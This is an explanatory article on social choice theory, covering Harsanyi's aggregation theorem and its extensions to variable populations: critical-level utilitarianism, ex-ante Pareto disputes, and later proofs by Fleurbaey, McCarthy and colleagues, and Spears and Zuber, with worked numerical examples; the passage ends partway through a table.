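# Variable-population extensions of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

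## Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed set of people

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in social choice theory, the field that studies how a ranking of options for a whole society can depend on how good those options are for its members. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Roughly, if society and each of its members rank risky options by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. This closely resembles utilitarianism, the doctrine that one outcome is better than another when it contains more total well-being, and Harsanyi offered the theorem as an argument for it.

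Harsanyi assumed a fixed set of people, but many decisions, such as policies on climate or family benefits, affect who will be born and how many. In *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem* (2003), the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson extended the result to options in which the population depends on chance. Their extension starts from a fixed-population theorem close to Harsanyi's, so most of the disputes about his theorem also apply to theirs.

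### The 1955 result

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's ranking of lotteries meets a few consistency conditions, one can assign a number to each outcome so that the person ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. These numbers are the person's von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. The main condition, called independence, requires that if lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, then mixing each of them in the same proportion with any third lottery leaves A's mixture at least as good as B's.

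To find the numbers in principle, we can assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. If the person finds a middling outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so we can shift or stretch the whole scale and it will still represent the same ranking.

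Now suppose that each of n people has such a utility function and that society's ranking of lotteries has one too. Add Pareto indifference: if two lotteries are equally good for every person, they are equally good for society. Then there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every outcome x,

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

where u₀ is social utility and u₁ to uₙ are the individual ones.

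The reason is linear algebra. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Pareto indifference means that any shift of probability among outcomes which leaves every individual's expected utility unchanged also leaves social expected utility unchanged. A linear function that is zero wherever several others are all zero has to be a combination of those others, and the weights are the coefficients of that combination. (The constant b appears because probabilities always add up to one.)

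Pareto indifference allows negative weights, so society might count someone's gain as a loss. The weights also need not be unique: if two people have identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1 give the same sum as weights of 2 and 0. D'Aspremont and Mongin's *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* discusses how to fix both problems. A stronger Pareto principle, on which an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is socially better, makes the weights positive. Uniqueness requires a further condition, that for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. The theorem also tolerates small violations of the Pareto condition. Nascimento (2026) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if society never ranks a unanimously favoured option more than ε below its rival, social utility lies within ε/2 of a weighted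 sum.

Pareto indifference applies here to lotteries ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome. One can also judge ex post, by the outcome itself. A coin toss for a prize treats two people alike ex ante, but ex post only one of them has the prize. Several of the disputes below are about whether to judge ex ante or ex post.

### Is vNM utility well-being?

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem concerns a sum of vNM utilities, whereas utilitarians care about a sum of well-being. John Weymark later developed this objection. A vNM function represents a ranking of lotteries, which does not guarantee that equal differences in its values correspond to equal differences in well-being.

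Suppose that two people's vNM utility is the square root of their well-being. In one outcome they have well-being 1 and 9, and in another both have 4. Their vNM utilities sum to 4 in both outcomes (1 + 3 and 2 + 2), so with equal weights society is indifferent. A utilitarian prefers the unequal outcome because its total well-being is 10 rather than 8. Applied to these people, Harsanyi's formula is a case of generalized utilitarianism. It sums an increasing function of well-being, here the square root, which gives priority to the worse off.

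In an exchange from the 1970s that Greaves reproduces in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi called Sen's refusal to treat vNM utility as the measure of welfare a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". More constructively, Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, pointed out that differences in vNM utility have a meaning in behaviour. A person's gain from moving from A to A′ exceeds the gain from moving from B to B′ exactly when that person prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A. But Sen's question was whether differences measured in this way are differences in well-being. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, concluded that logic does not settle the matter in Harsanyi's favour, and that the evidence mostly goes against him, since vNM utilities match poorly the differences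 in preference that experimenters elicit by other means. That leaves only a normative claim to justify treating vNM utility as the measure of welfare.

The Bernoulli hypothesis, named by the philosopher John Broome, is such a claim. It states that the value of a prospect to a person is the expected value of that person's actual well-being. A coin toss between well-being 0 and well-being 100 is as good for someone as a sure 50. This rules out the square-root people above, for whom the toss is only as good as a sure 25. Given the hypothesis, a person's well-being scale is itself a vNM function, and Sen's gap disappears.

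Sen's objection disappears if we assume that the utilities measure well-being, so its force depends on whether that assumption is reasonable. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, find it reasonable provided that the utilities represent people's good, free of irrationalities such as compulsive gambling, and express a rational attitude to uncertainty. Greaves goes further and argues that, before decision theory, the ordinary use of words like "well-being" settled which of two lives was better, and perhaps roughly by how much, but not the exact intervals. On her account, Harsanyi was therefore free to fix the scale in terms of risk, because there was no independent quantity that he could have failed to measure. If she is right, Sen's objection is a dispute about words, and so is much of the disagreement between utilitarians and people who want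 to give priority to the worse off, since both could rank every option the same way and differ only over what to call that ranking.

### From one profile to many

Greaves agrees with the critics that the weights raise a separate difficulty. Even if vNM utility has the right intervals within each life, the theorem yields weighted utilitarianism, in which one person's well-being may count for more than another's. Requiring equal weights doesn't help, because each person's utility scale can be stretched separately. Doubling u₁ halves a₁, so equality of weights has no meaning in Harsanyi's original setting.

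A profile assigns one utility function to each person. Harsanyi worked with a single profile, and his weights may depend on it. Sen had objected to this because he thought a utilitarian's weights should be fixed before the utilities are known. Mongin therefore restated the theorem in the multi-profile form usual in social choice theory, where a single rule must produce a social ranking for every admissible profile. The weights are then the same for all profiles and unique up to a common factor. The multi-profile form also makes it possible to state anonymity, the requirement that the ranking not depend on who has which utility function, since this involves comparing profiles in which people's utility functions are swapped. Unique weights no longer need an extra regularity condition, because the admissible profiles already include some in which people's utilities vary independently.

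This move requires some consistency in the rule from one profile to the next, and the framework presupposes that comparisons of utility between people make sense. Some critics call this circular. Broome replies, and Mongin largely agrees, that the axioms assume only that some kind of comparison is possible, and that the utilitarian kind is a conclusion. In Mongin's proof, the utilitarian kind comes from the independence condition. Once the social ranking depends on utilities alone, imposing that condition on society is equivalent to letting society compare people's gains and losses but not their levels. He thought the theorem was most useful for showing that some views are inconsistent with each other. For example, someone who accepts the other axioms cannot consistently judge distributions by the position of the worst off.

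### The theorem for prospects

Blackorby and colleagues kept the many profiles and replaced lotteries with prospects. A prospect lists the outcome that occurs in each possible state of the world. The probabilities of the states are known, fixed and the same for everybody. The theorem requires at least two states and three outcomes. Utility here means lifetime utility, a number for how well a person's whole life goes for that person. A life with zero utility is neutral, meaning that it is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. A fully informed and self-interested person with utility below zero would judge their life to be worse than one without any experiences. The position of zero doesn't affect any ranking when the population is fixed, but it matters a great deal when the number of people varies.

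Six conditions go into their Theorem 3:

- Individual Bernoulli consistency. The rule ranks prospects for every profile that satisfies the Bernoulli hypothesis.
- Social expected utility. For each profile, society ranks prospects by the expected value of some function of outcomes.
- Ex-ante Pareto indifference. If two prospects are equally good for every person, they are equally good for society.
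- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The social ranking of two prospects depends only on people's expected utilities in those two, whatever they make of a third.
- Minimal increasingness. If everyone has the same expected utility in one prospect, and everyone has the same but lower expected utility in another, the first is better.
- Anonymity. If people trade utility functions among themselves, the social ranking stays as it was.

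A rule that ranks prospects for all the Bernoulli profiles meets the other five conditions if and only if it ranks them by the sum of individual expected utilities. No single condition refers to addition or forbids a concern for inequality. Minimal increasingness is deliberately weak, and would let a society reject a gain to one person because it increases inequality.

The proof begins with a result familiar from social choice without risk (Theorem 1). Bernoulli consistency, Pareto indifference and independence of irrelevant alternatives together imply that a single social ranking of lists of utilities, with one number per person, applies to every profile. The same ranking applies to both expected and actual utilities.

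The decisive step is Theorem 2, which shows that adding the same list to both sides of a comparison never changes the ranking. Suppose there are two people, Ann and Ben, and the states are the two sides of a fair coin. The question is whether (3, 1), meaning expected utilities of 3 for Ann and 1 for Ben, is better than (2, 2).

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
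| B | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| A′ | (6, 2) | (−4, −2) | (1, 0) |
| B′ | (4, 4) | (−4, −2) | (0, 1) |

A and B have the same outcome on tails. Society ranks prospects by an expected value, so tails adds the same amount to both, and their ranking depends only on their outcomes on heads. A′ and B′ also share an outcome on tails, and on heads they have the same outcomes as A and B respectively. So society must rank A′ against B′ just as it ranks A against B. In terms of expected utilities, we can therefore subtract (2, 1) from both (3, 1) and (2, 2) without changing their ranking, which leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1). These differ only in who gets the 1, so by anonymity they are equally good, and therefore so are (3, 1) and (2, 2).

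Blackorby and colleagues showed in their 1999 survey that the same procedure works for any two lists with equal totals. Each round sorts both lists from highest to lowest, then subtracts the smaller of the two entries at each position from both. With n people, at most n rounds reduce both lists to zeros. Every round preserves the ranking of the two lists, so the original lists are equally good. If the totals differ, each list is as good as an equal distribution of its own total, so minimal increasingness ranks the list with the larger total higher.

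### Without the Bernoulli hypothesis

Dropping the Bernoulli hypothesis and requiring only that individuals satisfy expected utility gives a weaker assumption with a single profile but a stronger one with many, because the rule must then handle more profiles. Theorem 4 in the 2003 paper shows that no rule can do this while satisfying the other five conditions.

To see why, suppose that in some profiles the value of a prospect to each person is the cube of that person's expected vNM utility. These people still rank prospects by expected utility, since cubing preserves order. By the previous argument, society must add up their expected vNM utilities, which are the cube roots of the values. For people who satisfy the Bernoulli hypothesis, society must add up the values themselves. These requirements conflict, because the same social ranking of lists of values must apply in both cases. For example,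 the sum of the values ranks (8, 0) above (1, 1), by 8 to 2, but the sum of the cube roots ranks them equally, at 2 each.

Blackorby and colleagues regard Theorems 3 and 4 together as a strong argument for utilitarianism. That seems a little quick, because the impossibility also gives reason to doubt the demand for a single ranking of utility lists that ignores how people's well-being relates to their attitudes to risk. The contradiction disappears if we consider only one profile. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark proved that society then ranks prospects by a sum of transformed utilities, which is generalized utilitarianism again. Someone who doubts the Bernoulli hypothesis can therefore avoid the contradiction by keeping to one profile, but loses everything the many profiles made possible.

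### Diamond's objection

The cancelling step relied on expected utility for society, which the economist Peter Diamond criticized in 1967. Suppose Ann and Ben both want an indivisible good. Whoever gets it has utility 1, and the other has 0. Society can give it to Ann or toss a fair coin. By anonymity, "Ann has it" and "Ben has it" are equally good outcomes, so an even chance of each has the same expected social value as either, and the toss is no better than giving the good to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was clearly better because it gives Ben a fair chance, and Sen agreed. Their remedy is to keep the ex-ante viewpoint but give up expected utility for society, for instance by ranking prospects with a rule averse to inequality in expected utilities. Such a rule prefers the toss, with expected utilities (½, ½), to giving Ann the good, with (1, 0).

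Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality" (the phrase is from its title), because the axioms that apply to a rational individual also apply to anyone who chooses for society. This will not persuade someone who thinks Diamond's case is a counterexample to the axioms. An argument from consistency over time is stronger. If the coin lands in Ann's favour, giving her the good is now the option that society ranked below tossing, so it seems that society should toss again, and keep tossing.

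Diamond's side can answer that Ben has had his chance, and that Ann's getting the good after a fair toss is a different outcome from her getting it outright. But once outcomes include their own history in this way, a preference for the toss no longer violates expected utility. What the theorem still demands is that the difference show up in somebody's well-being. If being denied a fair chance makes Ben's life go worse, the sum registers it; if unfairness can be bad without being bad for anyone, the theorem has no room for it, and Diamond's objection stands. (People who care about equality in the final outcomes, as opposed to equality of chances, have a different target, ex-ante Pareto.)

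### Total or average

Even if all the axioms are granted, the theorem does not determine whether society should maximize total or average utility. For a fixed number of people, n, the two rank all options identically, because dividing the total by n does not change the ranking. Subtracting a fixed amount, called a critical level, for each person alive does not change it either. In his dictionary entry on utility comparisons, Harsanyi noted that there are arguments for defining social utility as the mean, referred the reader to his 1955 article for them, and added that the choice matters only for population policies. He did not make the choice there. A passage of his quoted in the online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* equates social welfare with the arithmetical mean, but it concerns an observer with an equal chance of being anyone in a given society and does not address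 how large the society should be. Mongin calls the average rule Harsanyi's favourite.

When the number of people varies, the total and average rules can rank options differently. Ten people at a lifetime utility of 5 have a total of 50 and an average of 5, while twenty people at 3 have a total of 60 and an average of 3, so the total rule ranks the larger population higher and the average rule ranks it lower. Pareto indifference doesn't settle which option is better, because it compares how good two options are for the same people, and ten of the twenty exist in only one of them.

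## Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's theorems for changing populations

To compare ten people at a lifetime utility of 5 with twenty people at 3, we need to know what it is worth to add a person. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, expressed this as a critical level: the lifetime utility at which an extra person, with everyone else unaffected, makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Their paper leaves risk aside. From a set of axioms they derived critical-level generalized utilitarianism, a class of rules that rank outcomes by

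Σᵢ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)]

where the sum runs over everyone who ever lives, uᵢ is person i's lifetime utility, α is the critical level and g is an increasing function. As in generalized utilitarianism, g can give priority to the worse off. If g leaves utilities as they are, the rule is critical-level utilitarianism, and if α is also zero, it is total utilitarianism.

With a critical level of 1 and no transformation, the ten people score 10 × (5 − 1) = 40 and the twenty score 20 × (3 − 1) = 40. The larger population ranks higher at any lower level and lower at any higher level. In *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) studied a planner who divides a fixed stock of one resource equally among however many people the planner creates. Suppose the stock is 100 units and utility is the square root of consumption. With a critical level of 1, the best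 population is 25 people, each with 4 units and a utility of 2. With a level of ½, it is 100 people with 1 unit each. (The average rule would create a single person, whatever the stock.) Doubling the stock doubles the best population, and Blackorby and colleagues proved that, under a few technical conditions, this proportionality characterizes the critical-level rules.

These rules use the same critical level whatever the rest of the population is like, whereas average utilitarianism uses the average utility of the rest of the population as its critical level. Suppose that a hundred people have lived and died, and a couple could have a child with a lifetime utility of 5. If the dead averaged 2, the child raises the average, and if they averaged 8, the child lowers it, so an average utilitarian would need to know how well the dead lived to decide whether the couple should have the child. In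 *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995) excluded this dependence with an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead, which led them to critical-level generalized utilitarianism. In their model, options can differ in people's dates of birth and lengths of life as well as in population size and lifetime utilities. They also found that the model rules out social discounting, which gives well-being less weight because it comes later.

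The dead are only one example of people whom a decision cannot affect. Spears and Zuber (2021) point out in *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population* that, given anonymity, the axiom amounts to a form of existence independence, which means that the ranking of two options does not depend on whether unaffected people exist.

### Lotteries over populations

Bossert, Donaldson and Blackorby (1998), in *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles*, extended the approach to lotteries whose outcomes have different populations. Suppose that existence independence holds for outcomes without risk, and that society ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function of outcomes. Add anonymity, continuity, a Pareto principle for riskless outcomes and the existence of at least one critical level. (Spears and Zuber note that the 1998 paper assumed a critical level without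 listing it as an axiom.) Then society must maximize the expected value of

φ( Σᵢ [g(uᵢ) − g(α)] )

where φ is a second increasing function, which these axioms do not determine. It makes no difference when there is no risk, because an increasing function of the sum ranks outcomes as the sum does. When there is risk, φ determines society's attitude to gambles over the total.

Extending existence independence to lotteries does not remove φ. In Spears and Zuber's counterexample, each life contributes a factor, which equals 1 at the critical level, and society maximizes the expected product of these factors. If a good life contributes a factor of 2, two such lives for certain give an expected product of 4, while an even chance of one or three gives (2 + 8)/2 = 5, so society prefers the gamble. Adding another such life to both options doubles these values to 8 and 10 and leaves the ranking unchanged,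 as existence independence requires. An additive rule would be indifferent, since the expected number of good lives is the same in both options.

Spears and Zuber therefore add an axiom of risk neutrality in population size, which applies when everyone who might exist would have the same utility. Under this axiom, an even chance of 5 or 15 billion lives is as good as 10 billion lives for certain. Together with existence independence for lotteries, the axiom removes φ. In the 2003 paper, ex-ante Pareto indifference and the Bernoulli hypothesis remove both φ and g, because the fixed-population theorem requires society to rank prospects for the same people by the sum of their expected utilities, and no rule with a curved φ or g does that for every population.

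### People who might never exist

Ex-ante Pareto indifference is difficult to apply when a person might not exist. Blackorby and colleagues give an example with two states. Person 1 exists in both, with utilities of 10 and 20. Person 2 has a utility of 12 in state 1 and does not exist in state 2. If the states are equally likely, person 1's expected utility is 15. But person 2 has no utility in state 2 to average with the 12, because Blackorby and colleagues think no utility number can be reasonably interpreted for someone who does not exist. They therefore define a person's ex-ante utility only for prospects in which that person exists in every state. Their Pareto condition covers only complete prospects, in which anyone who exists in one state exists in every state.

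Suppose Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had instead assigned non-existence a utility of zero. Person 2's expected utility would be 6, the same as if person 2 had 12 in state 1 and a neutral life in state 2. By Pareto indifference, these two prospects would be equally good, so the critical level would have to be zero. Any other number for non-existence would become the critical level in the same way. Because they leave the utility of non-existence undefined, the Pareto condition doesn't settle the value of adding people, and they need a separate axiom for that. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, instead include non-existence in a person's prospects.

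Most of the conditions from the fixed-population theorem now apply within each population separately. Anonymity is stronger and also applies across prospects with different people. If Ann and Ben have expected utilities of 3 and 1 in one complete prospect, and Carla and Dev have 3 and 1 in another, the two prospects are equally good. Theorem 5 shows that these conditions, without social expected utility and minimal increasingness, imply a single ranking of lists of expected utilities, of any length, that applies to all complete prospects. Theorem 6 shows that, under all the conditions, society ranks complete prospects for the same people by the sum of their expected utilities.

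Neither theorem determines how to compare populations of different sizes. A society that always preferred fewer people, and used total utility only to rank populations of the same size, would satisfy every condition so far.

### Filling the gaps

The critical-level population principle supplies the missing comparisons. It requires a fixed, non-negative level c such that, if a person does not exist in some state of a prospect, adding them to that state with lifetime utility c and changing nothing else leaves the prospect exactly as good as before. The level must be the same whoever the person is, however many others exist, however well off those others are, and whatever happens in the other states.

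Theorem 7 states that a rule defined for all the Bernoulli profiles satisfies this principle and the extended conditions if and only if it ranks prospects by

Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵢ [Uᵢ(xⱼ) − α], with α ≥ 0

Here pⱼ is the probability of state j, xⱼ is the outcome in that state, and the inner sum includes only the people who exist in xⱼ. The critical level α corresponds to c in the principle.

Comparing two prospects shows how the proof works. The first, x, is the prospect in the example. In the second, y, person 1 has 18 in both states and nobody else exists. The states are equally likely and the critical level is 5. A dash means that person 2 does not exist.

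| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (10, 12) | (20, –) | (15, –) | 13.5 |
| x, completed | (10, 12) | (20, 5) | (15, 8.5) | 13.5 |
| y | (18, –) | (18, –) | (18, –) | 13 |
| y, completed | (18, 5) | (18, 5) | (18, 5) | 13 |

The score of x is 5 + 7 = 12 in state 1 and 15 in state 2, which average 13.5. Completing x adds a life at the critical level to state 2, and that life contributes 5 − 5 = 0.

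The proof fills every gap in this way. The critical-level population principle implies that each insertion leaves a prospect as good as before, so x and y rank the same way as their completed versions. If one prospect still has fewer people than the other, as y does here, we add people who live at the critical level in every state until the numbers match. Anonymity then lets us treat the two groups as the same people.

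We now have two complete prospects for one population, so Theorem 6 applies. The sums of expected utilities are 15 + 8.5 = 23.5 for x and 18 + 5 = 23 for y. Subtracting the critical level once for each of the two people lowers both sums by 10, so the ranking stays the same. It also cancels the utilities of the lives we inserted, leaving 13.5 and 13, the scores given by the formula.

Prospect x is better than y because the critical level, 5, is below 6. With a critical level of α, x scores 21 − 1.5α, since its expected total utility is 21 and its expected number of people is 1.5, while y scores 18 − α. Above a critical level of 6, y is better. The score of x can also be calculated person by person. Person 1 contributes 15 − 5 = 10, and person 2 contributes ½ × (12 − 5) = 3.5, which is the excess over the critical level multiplied by the chance of existing. Bossert and colleagues had already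 noted that their rules can be written equivalently in terms of weighted individual expected utilities.

Theorem 7 assumes that society ranks prospects by expected value when the population is fixed, and from this and its other conditions derives the same attitude towards risks about who exists. For example, one option could be two lives at a utility of 9 for certain, and the other an even chance of one such life or three. If we assign a utility of 5 wherever a person doesn't exist, the certain option has expected utilities of (9, 9, 5). In the gamble, one person has 9 for certain and two others have an even chance of 9 or 5, which the Bernoulli hypothesis values at 7, so the list is (9, 7, 7). Both lists sum to 23, so the options are ranked equally. Someone who prefers the certain population therefore has to reject either the critical-level population principle or one of the fixed-population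 conditions. Although the principle concerns only one person in one state, it excludes any special concern about the risk of a very small population.

### Critical levels that depend on the population

One might want the critical level to rise with the standard of living or the number of people already alive. Blackorby and colleagues allow for this by weakening the principle to what they call critical-level consistency. Each gap can still be filled at some non-negative level, but that level may now depend on how many people exist in the same state and on their utilities.

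Theorem 8 shows that, given the other conditions, the level can depend on how many people exist but not on how well off they are. The rules that remain are called number-sensitive critical-level utilitarianism and rank prospects by

Σⱼ pⱼ [Σᵢ Uᵢ(xⱼ) − A(n(xⱼ))]

where n(xⱼ) is the number of people in outcome xⱼ, A(n) = c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁, and cₖ is the critical level for adding someone to a population of k. The value of c₀ is arbitrary, because every outcome in the model contains at least one person and c₀ lowers all the scores equally.

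The proof compares a risky prospect with a safe one before and after adding a person. Suppose that Ann is the only person. An even chance of 0 or 20 is as good for her as a certain 10, so the two prospects are equally good. Now add Ben to every state at the critical level, which may depend on Ann's utility in that state. Write C(u) for the critical level when Ann has u. Ben gets C(0) or C(20) in the risky prospect and C(10) in the safe one. The two prospects are still equally good, and Ann's expected utility is 10 in both, so Ben's must also be equal:

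½C(0) + ½C(20) = C(10)

The same argument applies to any pair of utilities, so the graph of C is a straight line. In a larger population of a given size, C can depend only on average utility, because society ranks distributions with equal totals equally, both before and after a person is added. The critical level is then a multiple of average utility plus a constant. Since average utility can be any number, a sloping line would fall below zero somewhere, so the line must be flat to satisfy non-negativity.

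Without the non-negativity requirement, the critical level could simply equal average utility. The rule would then be expected average utilitarianism, which satisfies all the other conditions of Theorem 8. (In Theorem 7, where the level is constant by assumption, dropping non-negativity would only allow α to be negative.)

Blackorby and colleagues require non-negative levels so that adding a person whose life is worse than neutral, with nobody else affected, never counts as an improvement. The average rule violates this, because if everyone has a utility of −10, adding someone at −5 raises the average. That is a good reason to reject the average rule, but it rests on an ethical judgment about bad lives that does not follow from Harsanyi's conditions.

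The average rule cannot be saved by using the average as the critical level when it is positive and zero otherwise. This change avoids the objection, which concerns only populations with a negative average, but it puts a kink in the graph of the critical level. Suppose that Ann has an even chance of −10 or 10, which is as good as a certain 0. If Ben is added at the critical level, his utility in the risky prospect is either 0 or 10, so his expected utility is 5, whereas in the safe prospect it is 0. The prospects were equally good before Ben was added but are not afterwards. The proof does depend on lives with negative utility being possible. If every life were better than neutral, the average would be an admissible critical level.

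### What the axioms support

Theorem 7 assumes more about population size than about distribution. It derives the additive form, as the fixed-population theorem does, but it assumes that a critical level exists and is constant. Theorem 8 partly justifies assuming a constant level by proving that the level does not depend on utilities.

Existence independence, the axiom behind the work of the 1990s, can justify a constant critical level. Suppose that the critical level is 0 for the second person and 10 for the third. Ignoring c₀, one person at 20 scores 20 and two people at 12 score 24, so the larger population is better. If we also count an unaffected person with a utility of 20, perhaps someone long dead, the scores become 40 and 44 − 10 = 34, and the smaller population is better. Someone who finds this reversal absurd should accept a constant level. An average utilitarian already accepts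 reversals of this kind, so the argument has little force for them.

Both theorems also hold the probabilities of the states fixed, but many decisions change those probabilities. The 2003 paper extends the fixed-population theorem to options that differ in probabilities as well as outcomes. This works because the ranking of lists of expected utilities does not depend on the probabilities behind them, so the result for one set of probabilities applies to all. Blackorby and colleagues state that Theorems 7 and 8 extend too, but omit the formal proof because of the notation it would need. A journal version followed in 2007.

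In between, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) published their book on population ethics. In its chapter *Uncertainty and Incommensurabilities*, they characterize the same two classes of rules under uncertainty. They again use many profiles, but add that Harsanyi's single-profile approach could also be extended to variable populations.

None of these results determines the critical level. Zero satisfies every condition, so the theorems support total utilitarianism as much as any rule with a positive level. The 2005 chapter also considers replacing the single level with an interval. Under this approach, called critical-band generalized utilitarianism, one outcome is at least as good as another only if it is so for every critical level in the interval. With no transformation and a band from 0 to 2, neither the outcome with ten people at 5 nor the one with twenty at 3 is at least as good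 as the other. A level of 0 favours the twenty by 60 to 50, while a level of 2 favours the ten by 30 to 20. Adding a person whose utility lies inside the band makes an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. No level can then be used to fill the gaps in a prospect without changing its value, which is the first step in the proofs of Theorems 7 and 8.

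## Later proofs and disputes over the assumptions

The 2003 theorems assume ex-ante Pareto indifference, the Bernoulli hypothesis, expected utility for society, and a social ranking of all prospects. Since 2010, economists and philosophers have challenged or replaced each of these, and several of the newer proofs reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions.

### Equality in outcomes

The case against ex-ante Pareto indifference uses an example that Roger Myerson published in 1981. Two people each have an even chance of a lifetime utility of 1 or 0. In the first prospect, the same coin toss gives both of them 1 or both of them 0. In the second, one of them gets 1 and the other gets 0, and the toss decides which. Each person's chances are the same in both prospects, so Pareto indifference makes the two equally good. Someone who cares about equal outcomes prefers the first. (Diamond's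 objection was about unequal chances, whereas here the chances are equal.)

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2010) worked out a criterion that supports this preference. It replaces each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the utility level that would be exactly as good as the actual outcome if everyone had it, and takes the expected value of that level. One version calculates the level by averaging the square roots of people's utilities and squaring the result. Myerson's first prospect then has a level of 1 or 0, with an expected value of ½, while the second has a level of ¼ however the coin lands.

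The argument for overriding the two people's indifference is that society knows the second prospect will leave one of them with 1 and the other with 0. Each person is indifferent only because neither knows which of them will have 1. Fleurbaey's criterion evaluates a prospect by its final distribution when that distribution is known in advance, and it behaves like an ex-ante criterion when risk creates no inequality.

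In a higher-stakes version of the example, the first prospect gives Ann and Ben either 16 each or 0 each, and the second gives one of them 25 and the other 0. We can also add Carla, who has a utility of 49 whatever happens.

| Prospect | Ann and Ben alone | With Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Both have 16 or both have 0 | 8 | 15.2 |
| One has 25, the other 0 | 6.25 | 16 |

Without Carla, the square-root criterion ranks the first prospect higher, even though Ann and Ben both prefer an even chance of 25 to an even chance of 16. Nascimento's stability theorem implies that the further social utility is from a weighted sum, the more seriously society must sometimes override a unanimous preference like this one.

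Adding Carla reverses the ranking, although neither prospect affects her, because the first prospect no longer guarantees equality. Spears and Zuber make this objection with a similar case. A supporter of Fleurbaey can reply that equality is a relation among all the people there are, so Carla is relevant. This reply is easier to accept if Carla is a neighbour than if she died in ancient Egypt. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013) tried to avoid this problem in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*. They proved that a criterion of Fleurbaey's type can ignore the utilities of the dead only if it is utilitarian or has a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of aversion to inequality, but only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

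### Giving up expected utility

McCarthy and colleagues accept indifference in Myerson's example and drop expected utility instead. They start from a single ranking of individual prospects, meaning one person's chances of each level of welfare. The ranking applies to everybody, so it already contains comparisons between people. Three axioms connect it to the social ranking:

- Anteriority. If each person faces the same individual prospect in two options, the options are equally good.
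- Reduction to Prospects. If everyone faces the same individual prospect and is certain to end up equally well off, society ranks options as the individual ranking does.
- Two-Stage Anonymity. Permuting people's positions in one branch of a gamble doesn't change its value.

Suppose Ann has 9 and Ben has 1 for certain. Two-Stage Anonymity implies that this is as good as tossing a coin to decide who gets the 9 and who gets the 1. Each would then face an even chance of 9 or 1, so by Anteriority the toss is as good as one that gives both 9 or both 1. Reduction to Prospects implies that society ranks that last option as an individual would rank an even chance of 9 or 1. The same argument works for any number of people, so society must rank options by the average prospect, which gives an equal chance of being in each person's position.

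If the individual ranking satisfies expected utility, the result is Harsanyi's sum. But the theorem holds for any individual ranking, including one that leaves some prospects unranked. In one example from McCarthy and colleagues, individuals are cautious and multiply each step up in utility by the square of the chance of reaching it. Society then ranks (1, 1, 1, 1) above (5, 0, 1, 1), by 1 to 13/16. If the last two people have 0 instead of 1 in both outcomes, the ranking reverses, and (5, 0, 0, 0) ranks above (1, 1, 0, 0), by 5/16 to 4/16. Unaffected people therefore matter here too, even without risk. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, given their axioms, ruling out this dependence on unaffected people is essentially equivalent to imposing the independence condition of expected utility on individuals. Using their theorem to avoid expected utility therefore leads to the same problem as Fleurbaey's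 criterion.

Their variable-population theorem counts non-existence as a possible outcome for a person. An individual prospect might be a 50 per cent chance of a utility of 12 and a 50 per cent chance of not existing. The average prospect is calculated over a list of possible people, and we can always lengthen the list with people who will certainly never exist. When we compare two average prospects, lengthening the list gives both the same extra chance of non-existence, which should not affect their ranking. The theorem therefore needs one condition on the individual ranking, Omega Independence, which states that mixing two prospects with the same chance of non-existence leaves their order unchanged.

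If individuals satisfy expected utility, non-existence has a utility equal to the critical level, although Blackorby and colleagues refused to assign it one. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that this utility can represent how society compares a world containing one person with an empty world, which doesn't require existence to be good or bad for anybody. On this reading, the critical level is an ethical judgment already built into the individual ranking, so the theorem cannot determine what it should be.

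The theorem doesn't require a critical level. It permits an individual ranking that compares prospects by their value conditional on existing and treats certain non-existence as incomparable with everything else. Society then ranks options by expected total utility divided by expected population size, which is an unusual form of average utilitarianism. In the comparison that illustrated Theorem 7, x had an expected total utility of 21 and an expected population of 1.5, so it scores 14 under this rule. Since y scores 18, it ranks above x, whereas the critical-level rule ranked x higher.

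### Who is likelier to exist

Spears and Zuber keep expected utility for society but do not assume ex-ante Pareto or existence independence. Their main new axiom is about allocating chances of existence. Suppose Ann would have a utility of 2 if she existed and Ben would have 1. One of them can have a 50 per cent chance of existing and the other a 25 per cent chance. If everyone else's chances and utilities stay the same, the axiom implies that it is better for Ann to have the higher chance.

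Fleurbaey's criterion, extended to changing populations, can violate this axiom. The following example, from the 2021 version of the paper, has four equally likely states.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
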